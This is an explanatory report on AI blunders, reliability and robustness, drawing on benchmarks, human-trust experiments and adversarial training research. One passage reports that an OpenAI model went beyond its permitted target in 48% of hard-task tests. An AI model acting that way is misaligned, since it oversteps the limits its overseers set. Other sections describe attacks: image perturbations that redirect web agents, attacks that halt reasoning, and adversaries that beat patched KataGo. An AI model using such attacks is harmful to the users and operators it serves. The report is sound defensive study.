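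Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the standard one lets the model keep notes as it plays. With OpenAI's own harness, the same model scored 99.9% (Constantin, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, 2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

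This is the best recent evidence for the optimists. In March, AI systems made one blunder after another in these games, but by November the best system made very few. The scores exaggerate the contrast a little because they depend on how efficiently a system plays compared with people, so a score below 1% can include games that a system solved very slowly.

A different harness added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score without any change to the model, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. This makes it harder to tell how much of the score is due to broader training and more computation. The light repairs that Li and colleagues made to a robot's vision had a similar effect. High scores also may not require as much computation as the largest companies use. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run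 offline, though this score may not be directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's.

Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for neural networks, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model looked like a genuine advance. He thinks the key unknown is how robust its new ability is, and he expects many problems in open-ended tasks outside the tests.

### Easy questions asked more than once

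Tests with very easy questions show blunders more directly. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The team asked 18 models each question repeatedly.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each got at least one answer right in every family. But they answered all four variants correctly on every try in only 85.8% of the families on average, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

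Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, so the lower figure is not evidence of a further weakness. Someone who asks for the same kind of thing every day will eventually see mistakes, even if the error rate is only a few percent.

The questions also make models look worse than ordinary easy questions would. Each family began with a question that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong in four tries, and the team kept only those where a failure would look absurd. The comparison between models, however, supports the optimists, because strong and weak models differed mostly in how often they failed. Each of twelve representative models could solve at least 98.5% of the families at least once, but their rates of consistent success ranged from 18.6%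 to 92.4%.

More reasoning does not remove all these mistakes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols. This is probably because a model that misperceives the steam above a mug then reasons carefully from a false premise.

Models make some visual errors consistently. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, all from different companies, each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Asking again or taking a vote among the three models would not have caught the error. Elorian chose this example to illustrate its test, so it doesn't show how common such errors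 are.

Inspecting an image more doesn't reliably help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models tools for inspecting scientific images and asked 161 questions about them, three times each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet used its tools 3.6 times as often. These are specialist questions, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a blunder, and comparing two models doesn't show how more inspection would affect either one.

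### Accuracy and reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* tests single answers. For agents that carry out whole tasks, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures, which they group under four headings:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
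- Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy that remains when its tools fail, when data arrives in a different format, or when someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher for tasks the agent gets right than for those it gets wrong.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm results.

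An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² for outcome consistency on that task. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three headings and leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare disasters.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests used 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions, and again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool failures. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results, three of which appear below.

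| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Confidence matches success rate | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
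| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

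The headline comparison needs some care because there is no standard for how much reliability should rise with each point of accuracy. The consistency formula also gives a high score to an agent that fails every time. That is probably why the least accurate agent scores 0.80, while an agent with an accuracy of 50.3% scores only 0.55. An agent whose accuracy rises from very low to middling can therefore seem to become less reliable.

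The overall score may also make the newer agents look better than they are. It rises by 0.16 between the least and the most accurate agent, and about 0.13 of that comes from predictability. For the overall score, the team measures predictability as one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always claimed to be 90% confident would score 0.32 at the lower accuracy and 0.83 at the higher one, without getting any better at recognizing its own mistakes. The two agents scored 0.43 and 0.81. The measure in the last row of the table avoids this problem. A score of 0.5 there is no better than guessing, and the most accurate agent barely exceeds it. The most reliable agent does much better, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

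In *New Paper*, a post about the study, the researchers say they don't think agents based on language models are on course to fail rarely enough for these problems to stop mattering. They say unsupervised work with high stakes would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that does 100 tasks a day fails about once a day at 99% accuracy, and about once in three years at 99.999%. The study doesn't show whether the newest generation has changed the trend, because all 15 of its models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

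### Reasoning longer under attack

The tests so far involved no adversary, and Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks. The most encouraging result on attacks for the optimists comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied how much computation the models used to reason before answering. The models had no special training against these attacks. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

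The paper reports important exceptions. More reasoning did not reliably help when the rules left it unclear whether a request was acceptable, since a model can't deduce a rule that nobody has settled. Some attacks also targeted the reasoning itself, for instance by getting a model to stop reasoning early.

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) found in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* that extra computation can make agents easier to attack. Their agents carried out tasks on realistic copies of websites, and barely visible changes to one image on a page made them pursue the attacker's goal in up to 67% of cases. Some agents used extra computation, either to review their own attempts and try again or to explore several courses of action and pick the one that scored best. Both techniques usually improve ordinary performance. But when the attacker also fooled the part that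 did the reviewing or scoring, attacks succeeded more often than before, by a relative 15% for agents that reviewed their attempts and 20% for those that explored several actions.

These findings are compatible. The OpenAI models spent longer on the same input, which gave them more chances to detect a problem in it. The web agents passed the attacker's image to an additional component and then relied on its output. Extra computation is a good defence only to the extent that the attacker cannot influence it. In Go, more search also made KataGo harder to beat, but it remained vulnerable to attack.

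### Which failures have shrunk

The evidence fits the calculation with qⁿ fairly well. Wider training works best on failures that come up often in a varied set of tasks, and agents now cope with unfamiliar games at which they failed completely in early 2026. The strongest models make fewer occasional slips on easy tasks than before, but still too many for work that nobody checks. Errors in perception have been harder to reduce, and longer reasoning helps little with them.

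Some recent improvements probably come more from training against a particular fault than from scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI tested it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI built the test after a real incident had exposed the failure.

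Scale helps least when training never varies the feature that matters, as when the coin is always at the end of the level. It also helps less against an attacker, who looks for the rare failures that varied training is slow to remove.

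## The view that a blunder depends on what the observer expects

The explanations so far have covered what the agent trained on, how hard its testers looked and who attacked it. But the definition of a blunder refers to a competent human, so whether a mistake counts as one also depends on what people find easy. Reviewing a professional game with KataGo will turn up moves that lose points KataGo would have kept. People rarely call these moves blunders, because hardly any human would have done better, but they do call it a blunder when KataGo loses a ring of stones that an amateur could have saved.

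On this view, a blunder is a mismatch between the agent's pattern of errors and the human pattern, and does not necessarily mean that the agent has low ability overall. People know from experience that someone who fails at a simple task will probably fail at harder ones too. If they judge a machine the same way, they will misjudge it when its errors follow a different pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for an AI system.

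### How much one failure should count

Suppose an agent is either able or weak, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. The observer also believes that able agents fail a certain easy task 1% of the time and weak agents fail it 20% of the time. The agent then fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

probability that the agent is able = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.05

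One failure has cut the observer's belief that the agent is capable from 50% to about 5%. That might be reasonable if the agent were a person. But suppose it is a machine, and that capable machines of this kind fail 18% of the time on every task, whether or not people find it easy, while weak ones fail 35% of the time. The same calculation then gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.35), or about 34%. The observer should have become more doubtful, but a drop to 5% would be justified only after four or five failures in a row.

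The same observer will also be too impressed by a success on a hard task. If they think able agents solve it 40% of the time and weak ones 5%, one success raises their belief that the agent is able from 50% to 89%. At the true rates, it should rise only to about 56%.

Dreyfuss and Raux generalise this reasoning. Let p(θ, δ) be the success rate that an observer expects from an agent of ability θ on a task of difficulty δ. It rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Now compare an abler agent θ′ with a weaker one θ, and a harder task δ′ with an easier one δ. The model assumes that success on the harder task is stronger evidence of high ability:

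p(θ′, δ′) / p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ)

It also assumes that failure on the easier task is stronger evidence of low ability:

(1 − p(θ′, δ)) / (1 − p(θ, δ)) ≤ (1 − p(θ′, δ′)) / (1 − p(θ, δ′))

In the example, the ratio of failure rates is 0.05 (0.01/0.20) on the easy task and 0.63 (0.60/0.95) on the hard one. (The paper prints the inequality for failures the other way round, but its predictions depend on the version given here.) Examiners use models of this kind to score standardised tests, so they are a sensible way to judge people.

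The trouble starts when the observer has to decide how difficult a task is for a machine. In the model, they use a blend:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula from an observer who first guesses that tasks are as hard for the machine as they are for humans, then gets noisy information about what is really hard for the machine. The noisier the information, the larger λ should be. Someone who knows very little about a system may therefore be rational to project heavily, so Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error. An observer who tracked every type of task separately would avoid the distortion but might learn much more slowly.

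### Mathematics questions and a failure at every level

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which difficulty for humans did not predict the machine's success. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for people. It got about a fifth of them wrong at every level of difficulty, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

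The researchers then paid 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly. On average, they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. They therefore overestimated ChatGPT on questions that people find easy and underestimated it on questions that people find hard. A separate group of 222 made predictions about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell more steeply, from about 85% to 30%.

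The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT largely because people believe computers are good at mathematics, rather than because they project only partly. The participants with the highest opinion of other people gave estimates for them that fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT.

Next, participants saw ChatGPT's real answer to one question and revised their prediction for a second question, which was always hard. As the model predicts, a failure lowered their estimate more if people found the failed question easy. The effect was modest. In a regression, failing one of the easiest questions lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than failing one of the hardest. Difficulty mattered more after a success, with solving one of the hardest questions raising estimates by about 13 points more than solving one of the easiest. Part of that gap may simply reflect that a correct answer to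 a hard question is direct evidence about other hard questions. Still, in this experiment projection inflated opinions after an impressive success more than it lowered them after a blunder.

The ChatGPT of 2023 is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that its flat error rate describes newer models. The best models of late 2026 rarely fail easy questions on a single try, so human difficulty may predict their errors better than it did in this experiment.

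### Choosing who gets which task

Projection matters most when somebody has to decide which tasks to give an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux show that an observer who projects fully can never settle on using the system for some tasks and people for others. Suppose the observer gives the system only the hard tasks, and it does better than people. The observer concludes that it is more capable than people and should also do better on the easy tasks, so they hand those over too. If it does worse, the observer takes all the tasks back. Not using the system at all is stable, because the observer then gets no evidence that could change their mind.

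They tested this with two sets of mathematics questions. People had solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI's success rate was 66% on both. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then assigned ten questions from each set to people or the AI. The best plan was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers. Giving every question to the AI would yield 13.2, and giving every question to people would yield 10.1.

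For about half of the 117 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The others were given a "black box" that the instructions described impersonally. Of those who had Morgan, 34% gave it all the questions and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% of those who had the black box. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that making a system seem human encourages people to expect a human pattern of errors.

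The evidence for better decisions is weaker than the evidence for less over-use. In an earlier round with 309 participants, fewer people gave everything to the black box than to Morgan, but the share who chose the best plan was no higher. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the sets as grade-school and high-school questions in the later round because they thought the earlier participants had misjudged which set people found harder. Most participants chose the mixed plan even with Morgan. Someone who projected fully could not have kept to that plan, so most people either project only in part or learn to stop when they get enough feedback.

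### Useless answers that look more or less sensible

A blunder can also be an answer that misses the point in a way no person would. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to one of a stock of prepared answers that people have checked. The answers are therefore good, but sometimes they address a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install it, or might get a comparison of baby food brands. Neither answer is useful, but only the second is a blunder in this sense, because a person could conceivably make the first mistake.

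Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real exchanges for such pairs. They asked parents to rate how useful each answer was and, separately, how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in that way. They kept five pairs in which both answers were equally useless but one was much more reasonable. Then 905 parents and expectant parents each read three helpful exchanges followed by two failures. Some saw only the more reasonable answers from the pairs, and the others saw only the less reasonable ones.

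Trust in the chatbot fell after both kinds of failure, but it fell 75% more when the errors were unreasonable. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles. Among those who had seen unreasonable errors, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group had used it, compared with 3.3% of the second, though these percentages amount to only about 6 and 15 people.

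Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the gap in trust can't reflect a difference in its quality. But the more distrustful group didn't necessarily reason badly. They had read five exchanges and didn't know how Dewey worked, and they would have been right to look for another adviser if a human one had answered a question about car seats with a comparison of baby foods.

### Mistakes that people notice

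Psychologists had found something similar long before chatbots. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. Some aids missed easy targets, and others missed only difficult ones. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and they performed worse themselves. This form of projection is harmful because people most need help on the difficult trials. A second experiment found much the same whether the aid missed targets or reported ones that weren't there.

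In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) tested how accurate people thought three invented classifiers were. Each classifier mislabelled 8 of 30 sentences, an accuracy of 73%. In the sentences, shoppers described either a jacket or a laptop, and participants saw each sentence with the classifier's label. Some sentences were easy to classify, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too", and others were impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Participants put the accuracy at 66% when the mistakes were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on impossible ones.

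Most of the gap in perceived accuracy could arise because participants didn't notice the mistakes on impossible sentences. That would be a simpler explanation of these figures than people punishing easy mistakes more severely. Participants also marked whether they agreed with each label. They agreed with 64% of the labels from the classifier that erred on easy sentences, and with 86% from the one that erred on impossible sentences. When a sentence could describe either product, many accepted whatever label they saw. If so, easy mistakes harm a system's reputation partly because people can recognize them as mistakes.

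Müller's own study avoids this problem by making the mistakes visible. In her first experiment, 33 people watched image sequences of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI system highlighted everyone it had supposedly detected, and participants rated its work from 0 to 100. Perfect detection received an average rating of 95.0. When the system missed someone who was hard to see, the rating fell to 66.2, and when it missed someone in plain sight, it fell to 53.9. Any miss therefore lowered the rating by about 30 points, and an implausible one lowered it by about 12 more.

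Participants only partly excused errors that a person might have made. Even when the missed person was barely visible, they gave ratings of only around 70. They also judged the system by how much danger the missed person was in, although the instructions explained that it could only detect people and could not assess danger. Among the hard-to-see misses, the average rating was 36.3 when the person was on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 when the person was far away and off the tracks. This difference of about 46 points was larger than the effect of plausibility.

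Danger may account for some of the 12 points, since the people missed in plain sight tended to be closer to the train. The pattern reversed for people on the tracks and close by, where implausible misses were rated slightly better than plausible ones, 44.9 against 36.3. These averages come from different scenes, so the reversal may not mean much, but it makes the separate effect of implausibility less certain. The study shows more clearly that people evaluate a system against the whole job they care about, here avoiding accidents, and not only against the task it was given.

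### Where people and machines go wrong

This matters only if machines make different mistakes from people. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared three sets of human labels with 13 image classifiers on small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, ships and trucks. Although the classifiers had learned from error-prone human labels, all of them were more accurate than the people, at 84.5% to 90% compared with about 82%. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as each other and different mistakes from people, even when they had learned from different people's labels or had different network architectures. Ruderman and colleagues had likewise found that differently built agents failed in the same mazes.

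People did nearly as well on photographs where the classifiers were unsure as they did on the rest, and better than the classifiers. But the classifiers also did worse on photographs that people found hard, as measured by how long people took and how often they disagreed. How hard people found a photograph was therefore a fairly good guide to the classifiers' errors, unlike in the mathematics experiment. An observer who assumes that machines find the same things hard as people do will be wrong mainly about cases that look easy to a person but are hard for a machine.

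A fair comparison of errors also has to allow for coincidence. Two observers who are each right about 90% of the time will agree often, whatever their methods. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. Error consistency measures how far the real figure exceeds this:

error consistency = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

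If the two match on 91% of images, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to photographs distorted in ways such as blurring or reduced contrast. The same setting can be much harsher for one distortion than for another, so the study sorted the photographs by how far human accuracy fell. People's errors matched other people's more closely than any model's did. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like. On mildly distorted photographs, several models came close to the human level on a related measure of how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Models' errors therefore do differ from people's, but the size of the difference depends on the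 model and the image, and it may shrink as models change.

A blunder may also surprise people because they expect machines to be uniformly good. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions in sets of 12 and estimate how a partner would do on the same sets. Without feedback, those with an AI partner expected it to get 3.0 more questions right than themselves, while those with a human partner expected a difference of 0.8. Participants also expected the AI's results to vary less from topic to topic. This expectation starts from an idea about machines, so it differs slightly from human projection, but it leads to the same surprise when a system that can do advanced mathematics miscounts the mugs in a picture.

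### Giving both sides the same test

The philosophical version of this view rests on a distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in 1965. A singer with a sore throat, for example, may know a song and still sing it badly. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. A machine may fail because a superficial constraint stops it from showing what it knows, and a person under the same constraint might fail too. Firestone therefore calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which equalise such constraints before drawing conclusions about deeper differences.

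Some adversarial images mislead people as well as machines, although such images seem to show that machines see nothing like people do. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues compared the two under more similar conditions. They designed small changes to photographs to mislead a group of image classifiers, after adding a stage to the classifiers that imitates the blurring of the human eye. People then saw the altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two labels. They made more mistakes on these than on the originals or on photographs where the same changes had been flipped upside down before being added, so the particular pattern caused some of the mistakes, not just the poorer image.

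People can therefore be fooled by images crafted to fool a machine, at least when they can't take a second look. A classifier, by contrast, is fooled even though it gets as much time as it needs. The experiment shows some overlap in how people and machines fail, but people usually have ways of recovering that these classifiers lacked.

Other comparisons have changed when researchers made them fairer. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that a reported difference in how people and machines recognise objects disappeared when they tested both under more comparable conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can hide a language model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra is an example, since its score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when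 only its harness changed.

Critics can also overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Critics who claim that any human would have avoided a mistake are often guessing. For instance, the amateurs who checked Lan and colleagues' Go positions failed to recognise many of the bad moves made by programs that used search, even with a hint.

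The argument works best when someone can name the constraint, remove it and show that the failure goes away, as Li and colleagues did when they corrected a robot's visual features. Without such a demonstration, one could excuse any failure by supposing that the agent had the necessary skill. This defence is hard to apply to KataGo, which lost its rings of stones despite having a full view of the board and plenty of time to search. The distinction also doesn't help someone who relies on an agent, such as a person whose robot has the skill to fetch soup but can't use it when the camera moves.

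### Safeguards built around human error

Even if a blunder is poor evidence of low ability, people may have good reason to worry about it, because their precautions are designed for human mistakes. Drivers slow down in fog because people see badly in fog, and supervisors check a new employee's most difficult work because that is where new employees go wrong. Slowing down in fog does not help with a detector that occasionally misses a person standing in full daylight, and checking the most difficult work does little to catch the errors of a machine that fails at random on simple jobs.

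The success rates from the delegation experiment show how this can reverse a comparison. On 100 mathematics questions, half from the easy set and half from the hard set, people would get about 50 wrong (11 easy and 38 or 39 hard), while the AI would get 34 wrong (17 of each). If a supervisor checked and corrected all the hard questions but none of the easy ones, 11 errors would remain in the people's work and 17 in the AI's. The AI would therefore be less reliable under checks suited to people, even though it is more accurate overall.

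An observer who reacts strongly to a blunder may therefore draw a sensible conclusion for the wrong reason. The failure on an easy question shows that the usual checks will miss some of the AI's errors, not that the AI is bad at mathematics. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which an accurate AI system made a team's results worse because the people in the team couldn't predict its behaviour.

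Copying a model makes the problem worse because every copy has the same weaknesses. Employees' weaknesses differ slightly, so one employee will often catch what another has missed. Even a second opinion from a different model may be less independent than it seems, since Liu and colleagues found that their classifiers often made the same mistakes.

The remedy is to redesign the checks, which can turn the mismatch into an advantage. An error that looks absurd to a person is easy for that person to catch if they look. Liu and colleagues combined human and machine labels with a simple rule and got better results than from people alone, machines alone or two machines together, which was possible only because people and machines fail on different images. The best plan in the delegation experiment also uses this difference, by leaving the easy questions to people. But it requires someone to find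 out where the machine fails, which can't be reliably predicted from what people find difficult. It also means paying people to do or check work that they find easy, which is often the work an employer most wants to automate.

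## Whether defences against known failures stop new ones

When a tester finds a maze in which an agent fails, the developer can add that maze to the agent's training. If training on a few hundred such mazes also removes most of the agent's other failures, developers can repair agents this way, and those who keep searching will eventually have few failures left to find. But if the agent still fails in mazes that closely resemble the ones added, the search is mainly useful as a warning about how far to rely on the agent.

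Both sides agree that agents can usually learn to handle the failures they have trained on, so retesting an agent on those failures can't show whether it will resist new ones. A better test is to search for new failures in the repaired agent.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training exposes an agent to attacks while it learns. For an image classifier with weights θ, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ) ]

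where x is a training image and δ is any change smaller than some limit. The inner maximum is the familiar search for an adversarial example, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that do well even then. In practice the two take turns, and the trainer has to make do with the worst attack that the search happens to find. If that search is poor, the result is an agent that resists poor attacks.

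An agent's task is more complicated because a false observation leads to a wrong action, which affects what happens next. Huan Zhang and colleagues formalised this problem in 2020 as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent observes the state s and chooses an action, and the reward and next state depend only on s and that action. In the new version, an adversary ν shows the agent ν(s) instead of s, where ν(s) must come from a set B(s) of states close to s. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the reward and next state still depend on s and that action. For example, a robot that observes itself a centimetre to the left of its real position might step off a ledge.

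They proved a limit on the damage. Let V(s) be the return the agent can expect from state s without an adversary, and V_ν(s) the return with one. Then in every state

V(s) − min over ν of V_ν(s) ≤ C × max D(π(·|s′), π(·|ŝ)), over all states s′ and all ŝ in B(s′)

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the policy gives to any set of actions in the two cases. If the policy acts almost identically on all observations close to the true one, no allowed adversary can do much harm. The constant C can be very large when the agent plans far ahead, so the proof is more useful as a reason to make policies steady than as a guarantee of a particular score.

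The training method follows directly. It adds a penalty, or regulariser, to the usual loss:

penalty = κ × Σ max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), over ŝ in B(s), summed over the states s visited in training

The number κ sets how much steadiness matters relative to reward. In the Atari game Pong, an attack that changed each pixel by at most one brightness step made an ordinary agent lose 21–0, but an agent trained with a penalty of this kind still won 21–0.

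Steadiness matters more in some places than in others. In 2022, Liang and colleagues proposed worst-case-aware training, or WocaR-RL, which also teaches the agent to avoid situations where a mistake would be costly. The method estimates what each action is worth if the adversary gets its way from then on:

Q_worst(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. A(s′) contains every action that some allowed alteration could make the policy choose in s′. Suppose a short route past lava is worth 0.95 and a detour 0.90. If an alteration could cause one false step beside the lava, the short route's worst-case value is about −1, while the detour's is still close to 0.90. An agent that gives ordinary and worst-case value equal weight takes the detour. The method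 doesn't require training a separate attacker, and Liang and colleagues reported better results under strong attacks than earlier methods, with considerably less training.

All these methods require the trainer to decide in advance what the adversary may do, so a policy that withstands tiny changes to its observations may still fall over when its opponent lies down.

### Sensitive directions and unplanned disturbances

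This training may leave part of the weakness in place even within a single type of attack. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, studied what she calls high-sensitivity directions, in which a small change to the observation greatly lowers the agent's return even though a random change of the same size has little effect.

A linear policy shows why the same change to an observation can be harmful in almost every state. Suppose the policy gives each action a the score ⟨w_a, s⟩, a weighted sum of the numbers in the observation s, and picks the action with the highest score. Adding εw_b to the observation, with ε > 0, raises the score of action b by ε‖w_b‖². If ⟨w_a, w_b⟩ ≤ α‖w_b‖² for every other action a, with α < 1, then b gains at least ε(1 − α)‖w_b‖² on each of them, whatever the state. The change therefore favours b in every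 state, which is harmful if b is often the wrong action.

To test whether this happens in neural networks, Korkmaz took a single random frame from an Atari game and calculated a small change that would alter the agent's action there. She then added a change in the same direction to every frame of a separate attempt. Her measure of harm runs from 0, for no loss, to 1, for a score as bad as choosing the worst action every time. Across six games, random changes had harm values between 0.03 and 0.08. Directions calculated by one method had values between 0.52 and 1.00, and between 0.31 and 0.99 when the frame came from a different game. A second method was much less consistent, and some of its directions did no more harm than random changes.

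Korkmaz also found that agents trained with the state-adversarial method share sensitive directions with ordinary agents. An attacker might therefore work out a change to the input using an ordinary agent, then use it against a defended one. She suspects that the games themselves contain features that help an agent score but are easy to disturb. If so, agents will keep learning them. The training may still help, because a defended agent can be less sensitive than an ordinary one along a direction they share.

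A broader comparison by Chen and colleagues examined how such methods cope with disturbances that their designers did not plan for. They trained 14 robust and 6 standard methods under normal conditions or with each method's own disturbances, froze the resulting policies, and tested them at four levels of disturbance severity. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task, the robust methods outscored the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level but only 5.1 at the most severe, where an agent most needs help.

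There is some evidence that a defence can also help against disturbances it wasn't designed for. Among methods that learn by continued practice, one that combines a trained observation adversary with the state-adversarial penalty was designed for altered observations. It did best when the team altered observations, and also when they altered the agent's actions instead. But when the team combined several kinds of disturbance, the strongest methods fell below half their normal scores.

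An agent that scores well under disturbance can also fail in another way. Two methods for training a robot arm to open a drawer both reached 99.6% performance, but one kept the arm's joints within their safety budget in 84% of attempts and the other never did.

Most of these disturbances were preset, so they are weak evidence of how a finished agent would fare against an attacker who can practise against it for weeks. The KataGo experiments tested this kind of attacker.

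### Patching KataGo

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy game to defend. KataGo's average play is far above human level, an attacker can only make legal moves, and there is no inherent conflict between playing well against ordinary opponents and against adversaries. The main weakness, the ring attack, was also already known.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began patching this weakness in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. According to a comment under *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's evaluations of many such positions shifted dramatically within two months. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search.

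Wang and colleagues continued training the adversary against the patched version, and the adversary began to win again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later versions. The table shows how often the newest ring adversary won.

| KataGo version | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training computation as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the patch | 97% | – | 10% |
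| May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |

In February 2024, between the last two versions, Wu added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training. This cut the win rate of the adversary that had produced them from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The next adversary built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games. Retuning it from an earlier adversary took 293 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's whole training.

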